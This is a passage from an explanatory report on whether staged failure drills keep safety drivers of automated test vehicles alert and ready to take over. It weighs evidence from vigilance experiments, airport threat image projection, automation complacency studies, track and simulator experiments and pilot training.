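|---|---|---|---|
| Before drills | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |
| After drills, if the driver only responds more readily | 90% | 19% | 2.17 |
| After drills, if the driver tells failures apart better | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |

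A false alarm here is an unneeded takeover, in which the driver brakes or swerves while the ADS is handling the road correctly. This is itself a hazard. Suppose that ten of 1,000 odd-looking moments are real failures. Before the drills, the driver catches seven failures and takes over needlessly about 50 times. If the drills merely make the driver readier to respond, the driver catches nine and takes over needlessly about 185 times, which is nearly 70 more unneeded takeovers for each extra failure caught. That could still be worthwhile if the failures are deadly and the takeovers gentle, but a company that logs only the failures caught won't know how many unneeded takeovers the drills added.

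Real driving is continuous, with no discrete moments to count. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, relays the same complaint about laboratory watch-keeping, where researchers often have to divide a continuous task into artificial trials before they can calculate d′. A company would do better to report unneeded takeovers per hour alongside its catch rate.

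Drivers may need to respond more readily. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for common and rare targets. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so 1.8 is probably too high, but the pattern is consistent. If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to respond, reducing that reluctance should counteract the effect.

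The people in those experiments were all looking at the picture in front of them, but a safety driver might not be watching the road. Suppose an attentive driver catches 90 percent of failures and takes over unnecessarily in 5 percent of harmless moments, for a d′ of 2.93. If the same driver spends half the time looking at a phone and never responds while doing so, the rates fall to 45 and 2.5 percent, and d′ drops to 1.83. Drills that got this driver to watch the road again would double the unneeded takeovers, but they would also double the failures caught and restore the higher d′. An increase in unneeded takeovers alone therefore doesn't prove that drills have only made drivers jumpy.

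Drills could work by changing how readily a driver responds, which is the main focus of research on rare signals, or by changing how much the driver looks, which is the main focus of research on unreliable machines.

### Imaginary guns in real luggage

The closest working precedent is in airport security. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to introduce threat image projection (TIP), which shows screeners imaginary weapons at random during their shifts and records how they respond. Officials hoped TIP would make screeners more diligent. Many countries now require TIP.

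Threat image projection software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the image of a passenger's actual bag, varying its position and angle. The screener gets no warning. When the screener reports the weapon, a message immediately reveals that it was fictional. Screeners almost never see a real threat, so without this feedback they would rarely learn how well they detect one. At many airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum must take extra training and pass a test before going back to work.

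Decades of TIP use have not clearly shown that it helps screeners find real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airports have mainly used TIP to train and monitor staff, and that whether it might directly improve detection of rare targets still needed testing. The paper reports a benefit from a laboratory version, in which researchers added extra targets, with feedback, throughout a search task.

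TIP scores do seem to reflect how well screeners detect real threats. In four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats, screeners who did well on TIP also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that TIP can identify weak screeners. It doesn't show that TIP improved anyone's performance, because that would take a comparison with screeners who work without it.

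The same records suggest how many drills a company would need to rank its drivers. A screener's hit rate became reasonably reliable after about 100 projected threats. A safety driver who met two drills a month would take more than four years to reach 100. Drills might still reveal that a whole group of drivers is slow, but they would be a poor measure of any one driver.

The threats staged in TIP also don't always look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 projected threats from an airport where screeners had caught 88 percent of them. The raters judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic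 images are probably easier to spot, so the 88 percent detection rate likely overstates the share of real weapons screeners would find.

The problem arose almost entirely when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray. The raters found 65 percent of those images unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of the images with the weapon inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against dropping tray images entirely, because screeners would then have less reason to look closely at trays and might miss a real weapon in one.

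Failure drills have this problem in a worse form, because an airport can add a few weapons to the trays but a company can't induce steering faults near cyclists. The trigger rules for a careful physical drill confine it to straight, dry, empty roads in daylight. If drivers work this out, they have an extra reason to be alert on those roads but not at a busy junction, where a real failure would do the most harm.

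### Artificial signals in the laboratory

In the watch-keeping experiments that followed Mackworth's, researchers could add as many artificial signals as they liked. In a 1964 experiment described by Reece, Wilkinson had people listen for an hour at a time for tones that differed slightly in length from the rest. Listeners detected more of the real signals when he added 40 extra ones identical to them, and telling them how they had done helped further. The listeners also raised more false alarms, because signals were now more frequent and it made sense to report them more freely.

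Reece found something similar when the artificial signals became more frequent during the session but the real ones did not. Watchers normally grow more reluctant to respond over time, but here their threshold for responding held steady and their performance declined less. This suggests that the timing of drills within a shift could matter as well as their number, and that drivers could need more of them in later hours. However, that is also when a tired driver would cope worst with a physical drill.

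Budin found in 1965 that a few artificial signals steadied performance, but a large number made its decline worse. How closely the artificial signals resemble real ones probably matters too. When 82 university students monitored a display for two hours, artificial signals that were identical to the real ones and four times as common improved their detection of the real ones.

A 1968 experiment by Baker and O'Hanlon used a rate closer to what a car company might attempt. People watched for brightness changes for 90 minutes, and some groups also saw an artificial display once every half-hour. Overall, these groups did no better than a group that never saw it. In two of them, people were more likely to catch the first real signal after the display, but in those two groups a real signal always followed soon after, so the display may have told them one was coming. Reece notes that the artificial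 signal was also an unusual kind, so the result doesn't rule out that rare drills could work. It does mean that the successes at 40 signals an hour aren't evidence for a drill once a week.

In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had earlier shown how often people miss rare targets, tried concentrating the extra targets in short bursts. People searched through long runs with rare targets and no feedback, separated by brief blocks with common targets and feedback on every answer. According to Caruso and colleagues, the bursts made people more willing to report a target, and the effect persisted when targets became rare again. Wolfe's group later saw the same carry-over in newly trained airport screeners.

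This result is attractive to companies. A driver could experience a dozen failures in 20 minutes on a closed course, with no members of the public nearby, and still expect failures when they go out on the road.

But the bursts worked partly because people got feedback only while targets were common, so they seem to have based their expectations on those blocks. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every trial makes the effect of rarity stronger, since most of the feedback then confirms that there was nothing to find. In Song and Wolfe's test of road hazards, rarity made people reluctant to report a hazard, but only if they got feedback. A safety driver gets this kind of feedback all day, because every time they leave the ADS alone and nothing bad happens, they learn that leaving it alone was right. The carry-over from a burst may therefore fade faster in a car than in the laboratory.

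Training drivers with frequent failures can also backfire if failures are rare on the road. In the 1960s Colquhoun and Baddeley gave people a practice session in which signals were either common or rare, then a longer watch in which they were again either common or rare. Those who had practised with common signals detected more during the watch, but performance declined most steeply in people whose practice had not matched the watch. A driver who has just trained on the closed course may start a shift very alert, then quickly lose that alertness after finding that the car rarely fails.

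A company could also put the effort that drills require into a second crew member instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared inserted test images with double screening, in which two people check each case, and found that the inserted images did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Uber had removed the second crew member, the equivalent of the second screener, from its test cars.

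### Watching the automation fail

Search experiments provide little evidence about drivers who stop looking because the machine seems trustworthy. In 2008 the German researchers Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey studied this problem by having 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some participants saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training. The researchers then recorded how much information each person looked up to check the aid's advice before following it.

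People who had seen the aid fail did more checking. This is the most encouraging result for drills because checking is the behaviour that was missing in Tempe. The result came from a few failures during training, not from repeated failures throughout the work.

In a follow-up study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some people training in which the alarm system missed faults, and only told others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarm and were less likely to overlook a fault that it failed to report. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and just as likely to follow a wrong one, so their distrust of the alarm did not extend to the rest of the system.

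In 2016, Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell tested how well such lessons last. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated plant whose automation was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults, or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. The training had left the groups with different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during the test. People who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Getting used to one weakness may have made them more confident about the other.

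The narrowness of a drill's effect matters at least as much as its fading. An ADS can fail by doing something wrong, as the truck in Tucson did when it turned left, or by failing to do something, as the car in Tempe did when it kept going. Trainers have the most control over drills in which a steering command moves the car. A driver who practises on those may learn to wait for a tug at the wheel, but in Tempe there was no tug until it was too late, so the driver had to be watching the road. A drill for that kind of failure would have to remove a planned stop or delete a pedestrian from the car's perception, which is harder to do safely because there must be something in the road to stop for.

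Telling drivers that failures happen is the cheapest alternative, but in the follow-up by Bahner and colleagues it worked less well than having them experience failures. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* draws on findings that people search differently depending on whether their expectations come from experience or from instructions. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice doesn't cure it.

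A single failure may have a large effect. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than periods when the aid worked well. If that holds for drivers, one drill could affect them more than many hours without a failure, and a company might need far fewer drills than the watch-keeping experiments suggest. Only an experiment with drivers could settle how many are needed.

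### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Briefly returning an automated task to a person can interrupt long stretches of monitoring without a failure. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. Automation handled the engine gauges, and participants had to notice when it failed. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes before returning them to the automation. In another group, the researchers returned the gauges to participants according to how well they had been monitoring.

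In both methods Parasuraman and colleagues used, people did the task themselves for a while, and afterwards they monitored the machine better than they had before. Neither method required a fake failure or a surprise.

The experiment compares well with the evidence for drills, but it also has gaps. Its participants had two other tasks to do, and according to the review mentioned above, complacency arises mainly when people juggle tasks in this way. They resemble a driver alone with a logging tablet, as in Tempe, more than a safety driver whose only task is monitoring because another crew member takes notes. The experiment also followed people for well under an hour after the manual period, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts through a shift.

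The Tempe crash is not evidence against the method either. The driver had taken manual control earlier in the trip, but only briefly, which is a different experience from ten minutes of real driving.

The main drawback of scheduled manual driving is lost test time. Ten minutes in every 90 is 11 percent, so a fleet that drives 400 hours a day in autonomous mode would lose about 44 of those hours. Manual driving also carries the ordinary risk of a crash, but it adds no fault and needs no backstop. Because this safer option is already available, a company proposing physical drills should show that they keep drivers more attentive than scheduled manual driving does, not just more attentive than no intervention.

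### From the laboratory to the road

Recent driving studies suggest that the problem is more serious than it seemed, but they did not test induced failures as a remedy. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports experiments in which people watched clips of real traffic lasting a third of a second and said whether each one needed an immediate response. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and in 4 percent in another. People missed a larger share of the hazards when they were rare, even highly dangerous ones. This makes it less likely that a frightening enough failure will always get a driver's attention, though a driver on a real road has more time to react and can feel the car move.

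None of these experiments staged failures in a car that someone was supervising as a job. Applying their results to a drill programme takes several assumptions, and the weakest is about how often to run the drills. In a fleet of 40 cars that each drive ten hours a day, one real failure per 100 hours would mean four real failures a day. If each driver also met a drill once in 50 hours, roughly once a working week, the fleet would run eight drills a day, and drivers would still face a failure of some kind only once in 33 hours. No watch-keeping experiment tested events that rare. A drill every hour would be closer to laboratory conditions, but it would mean 400 drills a day, or 100 for every real failure.

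Airports can show screeners a steady supply of fictional threats because missing an imaginary gun in an X-ray image endangers nobody. If a driver misses an induced steering fault, the car leaves its lane unless the backstop works. That steady supply probably does more than any other feature to keep screeners expecting threats, but it is also the hardest to copy with physical drills.

Drivers may also learn when to expect drills. People who watch for signals keep track, often without meaning to, of how long it has been since the last one. Reece describes an experiment by McGrath and Harabedian in which gaps between signals ranged from nine seconds to five minutes. When all lengths of gap were equally common, people detected more signals after a long gap, as if they had relaxed after each signal and then grown watchful again. When nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a minute, they did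 best soon after a signal. Woven Planet's trigger rules can depend on the time since the last injected fault, and a minimum gap is a sensible way to avoid overloading a driver. But it also guarantees a quiet period after each drill, and a driver who notices this has a good reason to relax during it, even though a real failure could happen then.

Any other feature that distinguishes drills from real failures creates the same problem. A screener who recognises a projected gun by its odd angle can score well without getting any better at finding guns, and a driver who recognises a drill by its characteristic slow drift can do the same. That driver still has to steer, and so gets some practice at responding. But the company would record quick reactions to drills without learning whether the driver would notice a stopped lorry that the ADS had missed. Varying the faults would help, but it would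 also make each one less predictable for the trainer.

Apparent drills avoid much of the danger, so a company could run them every hour. But they train drivers to respond to an alert, and in the worst failures the alert comes late or not at all. A driver can look at a phone between false alerts and still respond promptly to each one, because the alert is a cue to look up. The experiment that DEKRA described supports this concern, since false alarms did less than silent errors to make people watch the road.

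False alerts also make true ones less believable. If real alerts come once in 50 hours and staged ones once an hour, 98 percent of all alerts are false, and a driver might reasonably check the road before responding. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) gives some idea of how much this could delay a response. When every trial contained a hazard, people responded 0.28 seconds after a warning that coincided with it. When only half of the trials contained a hazard, the average response time with a correct warning was 1.67 seconds. These figures come from separate experiments, so doubt can't be assumed to explain the whole difference. At 20 metres per second, a car travels almost 28 metres in the extra 1.39 seconds.

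A drill would probably work better if it rewarded watching the road instead of waiting for a sound. A trainer could ask at unpredictable moments what the car ahead had just done, or place an unusual but harmless object beside the road on a closed course and see whether the driver mentions it. The question exercises attention without a fault or a takeover, so it isn't strictly a failure drill. A silent signal on the dashboard or tablet would be easier to automate, but it would teach drivers to look at the screen.

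## Whether induced failures build the skill to take over

A driver who is watching the road when an ADS fails still has to work out what the car is doing (diagnosis), conclude that the ADS won't correct the problem (the decision to intervene), and brake or steer well enough to avoid a crash (control). Failure drills could improve any of these skills, but each needs a different kind of practice, much of which can be done away from public roads.

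Diagnosis is simpler for a safety driver than for an engineer, because in the moment the driver only needs to tell where the car is heading, not whether a sensor or the planning software has failed. Deciding whether to take over is harder, because a car that has not detected an obstacle behaves normally until it should have started braking.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed how often drivers make the wrong decision about taking over. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo Cars employees supervised a self-driving car as it followed a robot-controlled lead car at 70 km/h. None were test drivers or worked on driving automation. After the automation had driven almost faultlessly for 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about three seconds before the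 participant's car would reach it.

The car braked by itself for the first 30 participants. The other 76 had to act, and 21 of them (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

The researchers had tried to prevent crashes. All 76 drivers got reminders when they looked away for too long, and the reminders worked. Sixty had also attended half an hour of training, where they were told that the car would not detect some obstacles and watched videos of what to do. Sixteen of those 60 still crashed. Half of the 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, but they did no better. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel at the time.

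The drivers who crashed had seen the object. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' mistaken expectation, formed over half an hour of smooth driving, that the car would deal with it. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

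That explanation is probably right, but the evidence for it has some weaknesses. The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who had just failed to brake might well say they had trusted the car. Some participants reasonably assumed that a controlled test on a track would not let them get hurt, but that assumption would be dangerous on a road. Attention also still mattered a little. Among the 60 trained drivers, 38 percent of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't crash.

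At 70 km/h, a car three seconds from a stationary obstacle is 58 metres away. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 24 metres, so the driver has about 1.8 seconds to start braking. A driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake can no longer stop in time. Swerving is possible for slightly longer, if the next lane is free.

Professional safety drivers should make this mistake less often, because they know they are supervising a prototype. But some of the Chinese safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed had been instructed not to intervene too early. Following that instruction means doing just what the Volvo employees did. A company can fix this without a drill by setting a point at which the driver must brake if the car has not begun to. Drivers could then practise braking at that point.

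### A drift followed by a different failure

One part of the experiment comes close to testing a physical drill. Sixteen of the 76 drivers experienced two failures. After 15 minutes, the car drifted slowly into the lane to its left without warning, and if the driver did nothing, it steered back after 8 to 18 seconds. Six of the 16 did nothing. About 15 minutes later, the same 16 drivers encountered the garbage bag, and five hit it.

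These 16 drivers had therefore just experienced a silent steering fault with a built-in backstop, and five of them (31 percent) still crashed. Of the 60 drivers who had experienced no drift but had received more instruction, 27 percent crashed. This is only mildly discouraging for drills, because the instruction differed and the group of 16 was so small that its true crash rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 11 and 59 percent.

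Victor and colleagues suggest that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare a driver for another, or that the drivers' trust may have recovered within 15 minutes. The first explanation would be a reason to vary the drills more, and the second a reason to run them more often.

Some drivers may also have learned the wrong lesson from the drift. Those who did nothing saw the car leave its lane and then return, so they may reasonably have concluded that it could correct its own mistakes. Any drill with a backstop carries this risk. If the backstop ends the fault smoothly and nobody explains what happened, a driver who missed the fault will trust the ADS more. The debrief has to follow quickly, ideally before the driver supervises again.

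### Faults in cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, but the driver still steers. It is much simpler than an ADS, so its failures are easier to stage. In *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013) injected faults into the system while 48 ordinary drivers used a simulator with a moving cabin. Each driver first completed a drive with the system working, then a matching drive in which it failed.

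In two of the failures, the vehicle ahead braked firmly to a stop. When the cruise control did not brake at all, the driver had a little over five seconds before a collision, and 14 percent of drivers collided. When it braked too weakly, the driver had eight or nine seconds, yet 43 percent collided.

A likely reason is that weak braking looks like normal operation. Nilsson and colleagues note that a half-working system can confuse people about what state it is in, although it also lowers the speed of any impact. But partial braking doesn't always mislead drivers. In an earlier simulator experiment they describe, all 16 drivers took over in time when the cruise control reached the limit of its normal braking. Still, a trainer who weakens a fault to make a drill safer can't assume that it will be easier to handle, because it may be harder to recognise as a fault.

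The drivers also tended to steer into another lane instead of braking. That can work, but the researchers had faster vehicles overtake about every two minutes, and a driver in a hurry might not check for one. In another experiment that Nilsson and colleagues summarise, 85 percent of drivers steered when the cruise control failed to slow the car, only half braked, and 30 percent hit the vehicle ahead. According to Automotive Fleet's *What Happens When Autonomous Technology Goes Wrong?* (2019), the 40 people in a Mineta Transportation Institute simulator study likewise tended to speed up and steer after taking control rather than brake.

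Choosing whether to brake or steer is a good candidate for training, because untrained people tend to respond in a way that suits some failures and makes others worse. A company can instead teach its drivers to steer back gently when the car drifts and, usually, to brake first when there is an obstacle ahead. A simulator is an obvious place to teach this, because drivers can learn from mistakes there, such as changing lanes into a lorry, without hurting anyone.

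### Repeated takeovers

People get faster at taking over with repetition. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover times and found that drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover earlier in the same experiment. But many of those drivers got an alert to take over, and a second takeover within one session is weak evidence of how someone will respond a month later.

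Knowing what to look for seems to help as well. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify predictable automation failures, then tested them on both predictable failures and unpredictable ones, such as a mechanical fault or software error might cause. Before the predictable failures, the drivers changed how they monitored the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for the unpredictable ones. Everyone had the training, so the study can't show how much of the difference it produced, and predictable failures may simply be easier to handle.

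Drivers can learn some of this without experiencing a failure. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant gave 45 licensed British drivers either an owner's manual, a training package with online videos, or nothing. In a simulator, both the manual and the package improved drivers' decisions about when it was safe to switch the automation on. But the experiment did not test takeovers, for which knowledge is not always enough. The Volvo employees had also learned their car's limits in a classroom, yet more than a quarter failed to act on that knowledge in the three seconds when they needed it.

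The case for practice over instruction rests on that gap. A driver who has to recall a rule, apply it and then choose a response loses time at every step. With repetition, the driver learns to brake without working through those steps when there is an obstacle ahead and the car isn't slowing.

### Why unused skills fade

**Skill decay**, the loss of a trained skill through lack of use, affects some skills more than others. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. The trainees had kept most of their skill at handling the controls, but their memory for procedures, such as which step came next, had deteriorated significantly.

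Safety drivers have one advantage over those pilots because most of them drive manually every day, at least on their commute. This probably maintains their basic car control, but it gives them no practice at taking over from an automated system. A safety driver may have to grab a steering wheel that is already turning, or brake hard when the car shows no sign of a problem. The driver must also remember whether pressing the brake switches off the whole system or only part of it, and a software release may change this.

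Competent drivers act later when they are supervising than when they are driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers watched while a system steered and controlled speed. They made their first manoeuvre significantly later than when driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. In manual driving, most of them had responded to hazards proactively.

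Airline pilots are the best-studied example of skilled people whose machines do most of the work. In 2014 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows which control movements to make turned off.

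The pilots' thinking skills had held up less well. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Nearly all of them could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

Casner's team also made instruments fail, with the automatic warnings switched off. At least 15 of the 16 pilots noticed each failure and said so. But 12 then followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, 15 flew on until the aircraft warned them of an approaching stall, and half of the pilots set off that warning at least four times.

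Nearly all the pilots noticed the failure, but most handled it badly. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner's team suggest that the practice may have covered only a few familiar failures. The study had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost, and some may never have been good at handling such failures.

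Safety drivers, like pilots, have to disbelieve a machine that is usually right, though the details differ. A pilot with a faulty altimeter has minutes to compare instruments and can ask a colleague, while a safety driver has a couple of seconds but doesn't need to find the cause. Daily work with reliable automation rarely exercises this kind of judgement. If it fades over months, as skill at procedures did in 1971, a few hours of initial training won't be enough for a whole career.

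Aviation rules also suggest roughly how often to refresh such skills. When Casner's team wrote, US rules let pilots fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away from flying, but the limit was six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thinking. If takeovers are like instrument flying, safety drivers would need a refresher every few months, but not obviously every week. A company could easily arrange this on a closed course.

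### Surprise and variety in pilot training

Frequent practice can still fail to prepare people for emergencies if it is always the same. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 active 747 pilots through emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in standard training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways.

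Geven's explanation is that pilots in ordinary drills know which emergency is coming and when, so they practise the response without having to recognise that they need it. A failure drill for safety drivers could have the same fault. If the instructor says the car will pull right after the next bend, the trainee practises steering left but not noticing the pull.

This experiment showed that familiar drills were not enough, but it did not show that varied drills would be better. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether they would be in 2018, with 20 airline pilots in a simulator in the Netherlands. Each pilot spent about half an hour flying an unfamiliar light aircraft with engine and rudder failures. Ten knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and practised each failure in one long block. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied their timing,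 the side affected and the wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, but they got an explanation after encountering each failure.

Everyone then faced a new combination of failures, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control of the aircraft.

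The difference is large for such a small experiment. The researchers didn't assign pilots to groups entirely at random. They moved three of the more experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the two, which if anything should have helped that group. They tested the pilots straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

During practice, the pilots who trained with varied failures took longer to identify them. A training manager who judged the two methods by performance in practice would have picked the worse one. A car company that scores its drills by reaction time risks the same mistake, because the quickest way to improve the scores is to make the drills predictable.

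Varied practice helped the pilots only with new versions of problems whose principles they had already learned. In another test, the airspeed display gradually went wrong, a problem neither group had practised, and the groups showed no clear difference. For safety drivers, this suggests drills that cover the main ways an ADS can go wrong, with many versions of each.

Landman's pilots were in a simulator and knew that every run would contain a malfunction. They benefited from not knowing which failure was coming or when, and a closed course can easily provide that kind of uncertainty. Her result is sometimes used to argue for surprising people at work, although she did not test whether there is any further benefit from not knowing that a failure is coming at all. Public roads have much of an advantage over a closed course only for that last kind of surprise.

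### What each setting can reproduce

| | Simulator | Closed course | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on the driver | Partial | Real | Real |
| Other traffic | Simulated, in any amount | Staged | Real, but careful drills avoid it |
| Range of faults | Widest, including those that end in a crash | Wide | Narrow |
| Long uneventful hours | Possible, at a cost in time | Possible, at a cost in time | Part of the job |
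| Driver doubts that a fault is coming | Difficult | Possible during routine track work | Easy |

Simulators are weakest at reproducing **vehicle forces**. The cabin that Nilsson and colleagues used could move only 18 centimetres forwards or backwards and 27 centimetres to either side. One of their faults accelerated the car at a tenth of gravity, which at full strength would have used up the 18 centimetres in 0.6 seconds. The researchers therefore scaled the movements down, though drivers could still feel them. The slow drift in the worked example of a physical drill, at 0.3 metres per second squared, would use up the sideways travel in 1.3 seconds, before a driver who takes two seconds to respond had acted.

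How much motion a drill needs to reproduce depends on the skill being taught. A simulator with very little motion can teach a driver to brake for an obstacle that the ADS has missed, because the obstacle is visible through the windscreen. Learning to feel a faint tug at the wheel, or to judge how hard to steer back at speed, takes a real car or a very good simulator.

Aviation has faced this problem with stalls, which are hard to simulate accurately. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a 2013 experiment in which ten test pilots, nine of whom had stalled a real Boeing 737, judged four simulated versions of a stall. A company that trains safety drivers in a simulator could likewise ask drivers who have experienced a real ADS failure whether the simulated one feels realistic.

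Careful physical drills on public roads avoid traffic, so they give the driver much the same conditions as a test track. The driver doesn't practise deciding whether to brake with a lorry close behind, or whether the next lane is free. A drill in busy motorway traffic, which no track can reproduce, would teach more, but it would put the people in that traffic at risk.

Simulators are better suited to this lesson than either kind of road. They can put a motorcycle in the blind spot at the worst moment and repeat it until the driver checks. But the driver knows the motorcycle isn't real, so the stress is missing. Even in a real vehicle on a test track, some of the Volvo employees discounted the danger.

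A test track can evidently reproduce the boredom of long uneventful hours quite quickly. In the first experiment by Victor and colleagues, in which drivers got no attention reminders, three of the 30 reported extreme sleepiness within half an hour, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. If a company gave each driver a four-hour session on a closed course every three months, with one or two faults at unpredictable times, the sessions would take 16 hours a year, or about 1 percent of a full-time job. Hiring the track and a car would cost more than the driver's time.

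Doubt that a fault is coming at all is harder to stage, because a driver who arrives at a track for training expects trouble. But safety drivers also supervise software tests on tracks, and most of those shifts contain no fault. A fault injected during one of them would surprise the driver in much the same way as a fault on the road. The driver would have agreed in advance to occasional drills without knowing the day. This wouldn't reproduce the hundredth trip along a familiar street, but it would come fairly close without putting the public at risk.

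### Evidence from remote drivers

A company would most like to have comparisons between training settings, but the nearest recent work is about remote driving, which is a different job. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) studied professional drivers in Las Vegas who steered cars from a control station, using screens, a wheel and pedals. Two of the three researchers work for Vay, the company that runs the remote-driving service.

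Vay trains these drivers in stages. They start on private ground, where they learn to cope with the delay in the video link and get used to the manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state if something goes wrong. They move to public roads only after showing that they can control the car, and a safety driver is on board to intervene. Vay therefore introduces the emergency manoeuvre away from traffic and uses public roads to give drivers experience of normal city driving.

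That experience did seem to help. The researchers followed 14 drivers over about 24,000 kilometres. Abrupt braking, acceleration and steering became less common over roughly the first 600 kilometres, and the distance covered per minute levelled off after about 400 kilometres. The estimates are uncertain with so few drivers, but the pattern is consistent with drivers learning a good deal from ordinary work and then reaching a plateau.

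Hans and colleagues also compared two ways of preparing drivers for the area. One group learned each section of it in detail, including the worst cases, and the other practised representative scenarios. The first group braked less often and less sharply, but its drivers were far more experienced. Drivers with more than 500 kilometres of experience accounted for 77 percent of the distance in the first group and 9 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that experience could explain much of the difference in braking.

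Every driver trained on both private ground and public roads, so neither comparison contrasts the two. The study measured how smoothly people drove, not how they handled a failure, and a person can drive smoothly without knowing what to do when the car turns the wrong way.

A proper test would train some safety drivers in simulators and on a closed course, give others the same training plus drills on public roads, and then surprise both groups with an unfamiliar failure some months later. The final test could take place on a closed course for both groups. It would need many drivers, because each one can be surprised for the first time only once. If 28 percent of the first group hit the obstacle, as in Sweden, and road drills cut that to 14 percent, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Several companies would probably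 have to pool their drivers. They could start by comparing simulators with closed courses, which would also be useful and would need no road drills.

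## The risks a drill adds on a public road

The main advantage of running a drill on a public road instead of a test track is that the driver thinks a fault is unlikely. This also makes the drill dangerous, because the same driver has to correct the fault. Companies don't publish how often they run failure drills in traffic, if they run them at all, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Any risk assessment has to rely on how test vehicles and drivers behave, and on evidence from other fields that stage emergencies, such as aviation, where practice failures have killed people.

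### When the driver responds badly

The driver may **miss the fault**. In the worked example of a physical drill, the car crosses the lane line 2.4 seconds after the injection. If the driver misses the fault and the backstop is late, the car continues across the shoulder and hits whatever is there. Six of the 16 Volvo employees missed such a fault when their car drifted on the test track. It is an inference that a missed drill could end in a crash on a road, but only the backstop would also have to fail.

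Some faults leave even an attentive driver too little time to take over. In *Fault Injection method for Safety and Controllability Evaluation of Automated Driving*, Juez Uriagereka, Lattarulo and colleagues injected faults into a simulated automated car taking a city corner at up to 45 km/h. They measured how long each fault could last before the car strayed 0.655 metres from the middle of its lane or its steering reached its limit. They report 177 milliseconds for a lasting fault in satellite positioning, during which a car at 45 km/h travels 2.2 metres. The worst cases in their comparison of steering and positioning faults allowed a little over 0.6 seconds. A straight road would be more forgiving than a corner, but no driver notices a fault and takes over in 177 milliseconds, so a drill with that fault would test only the backstop.

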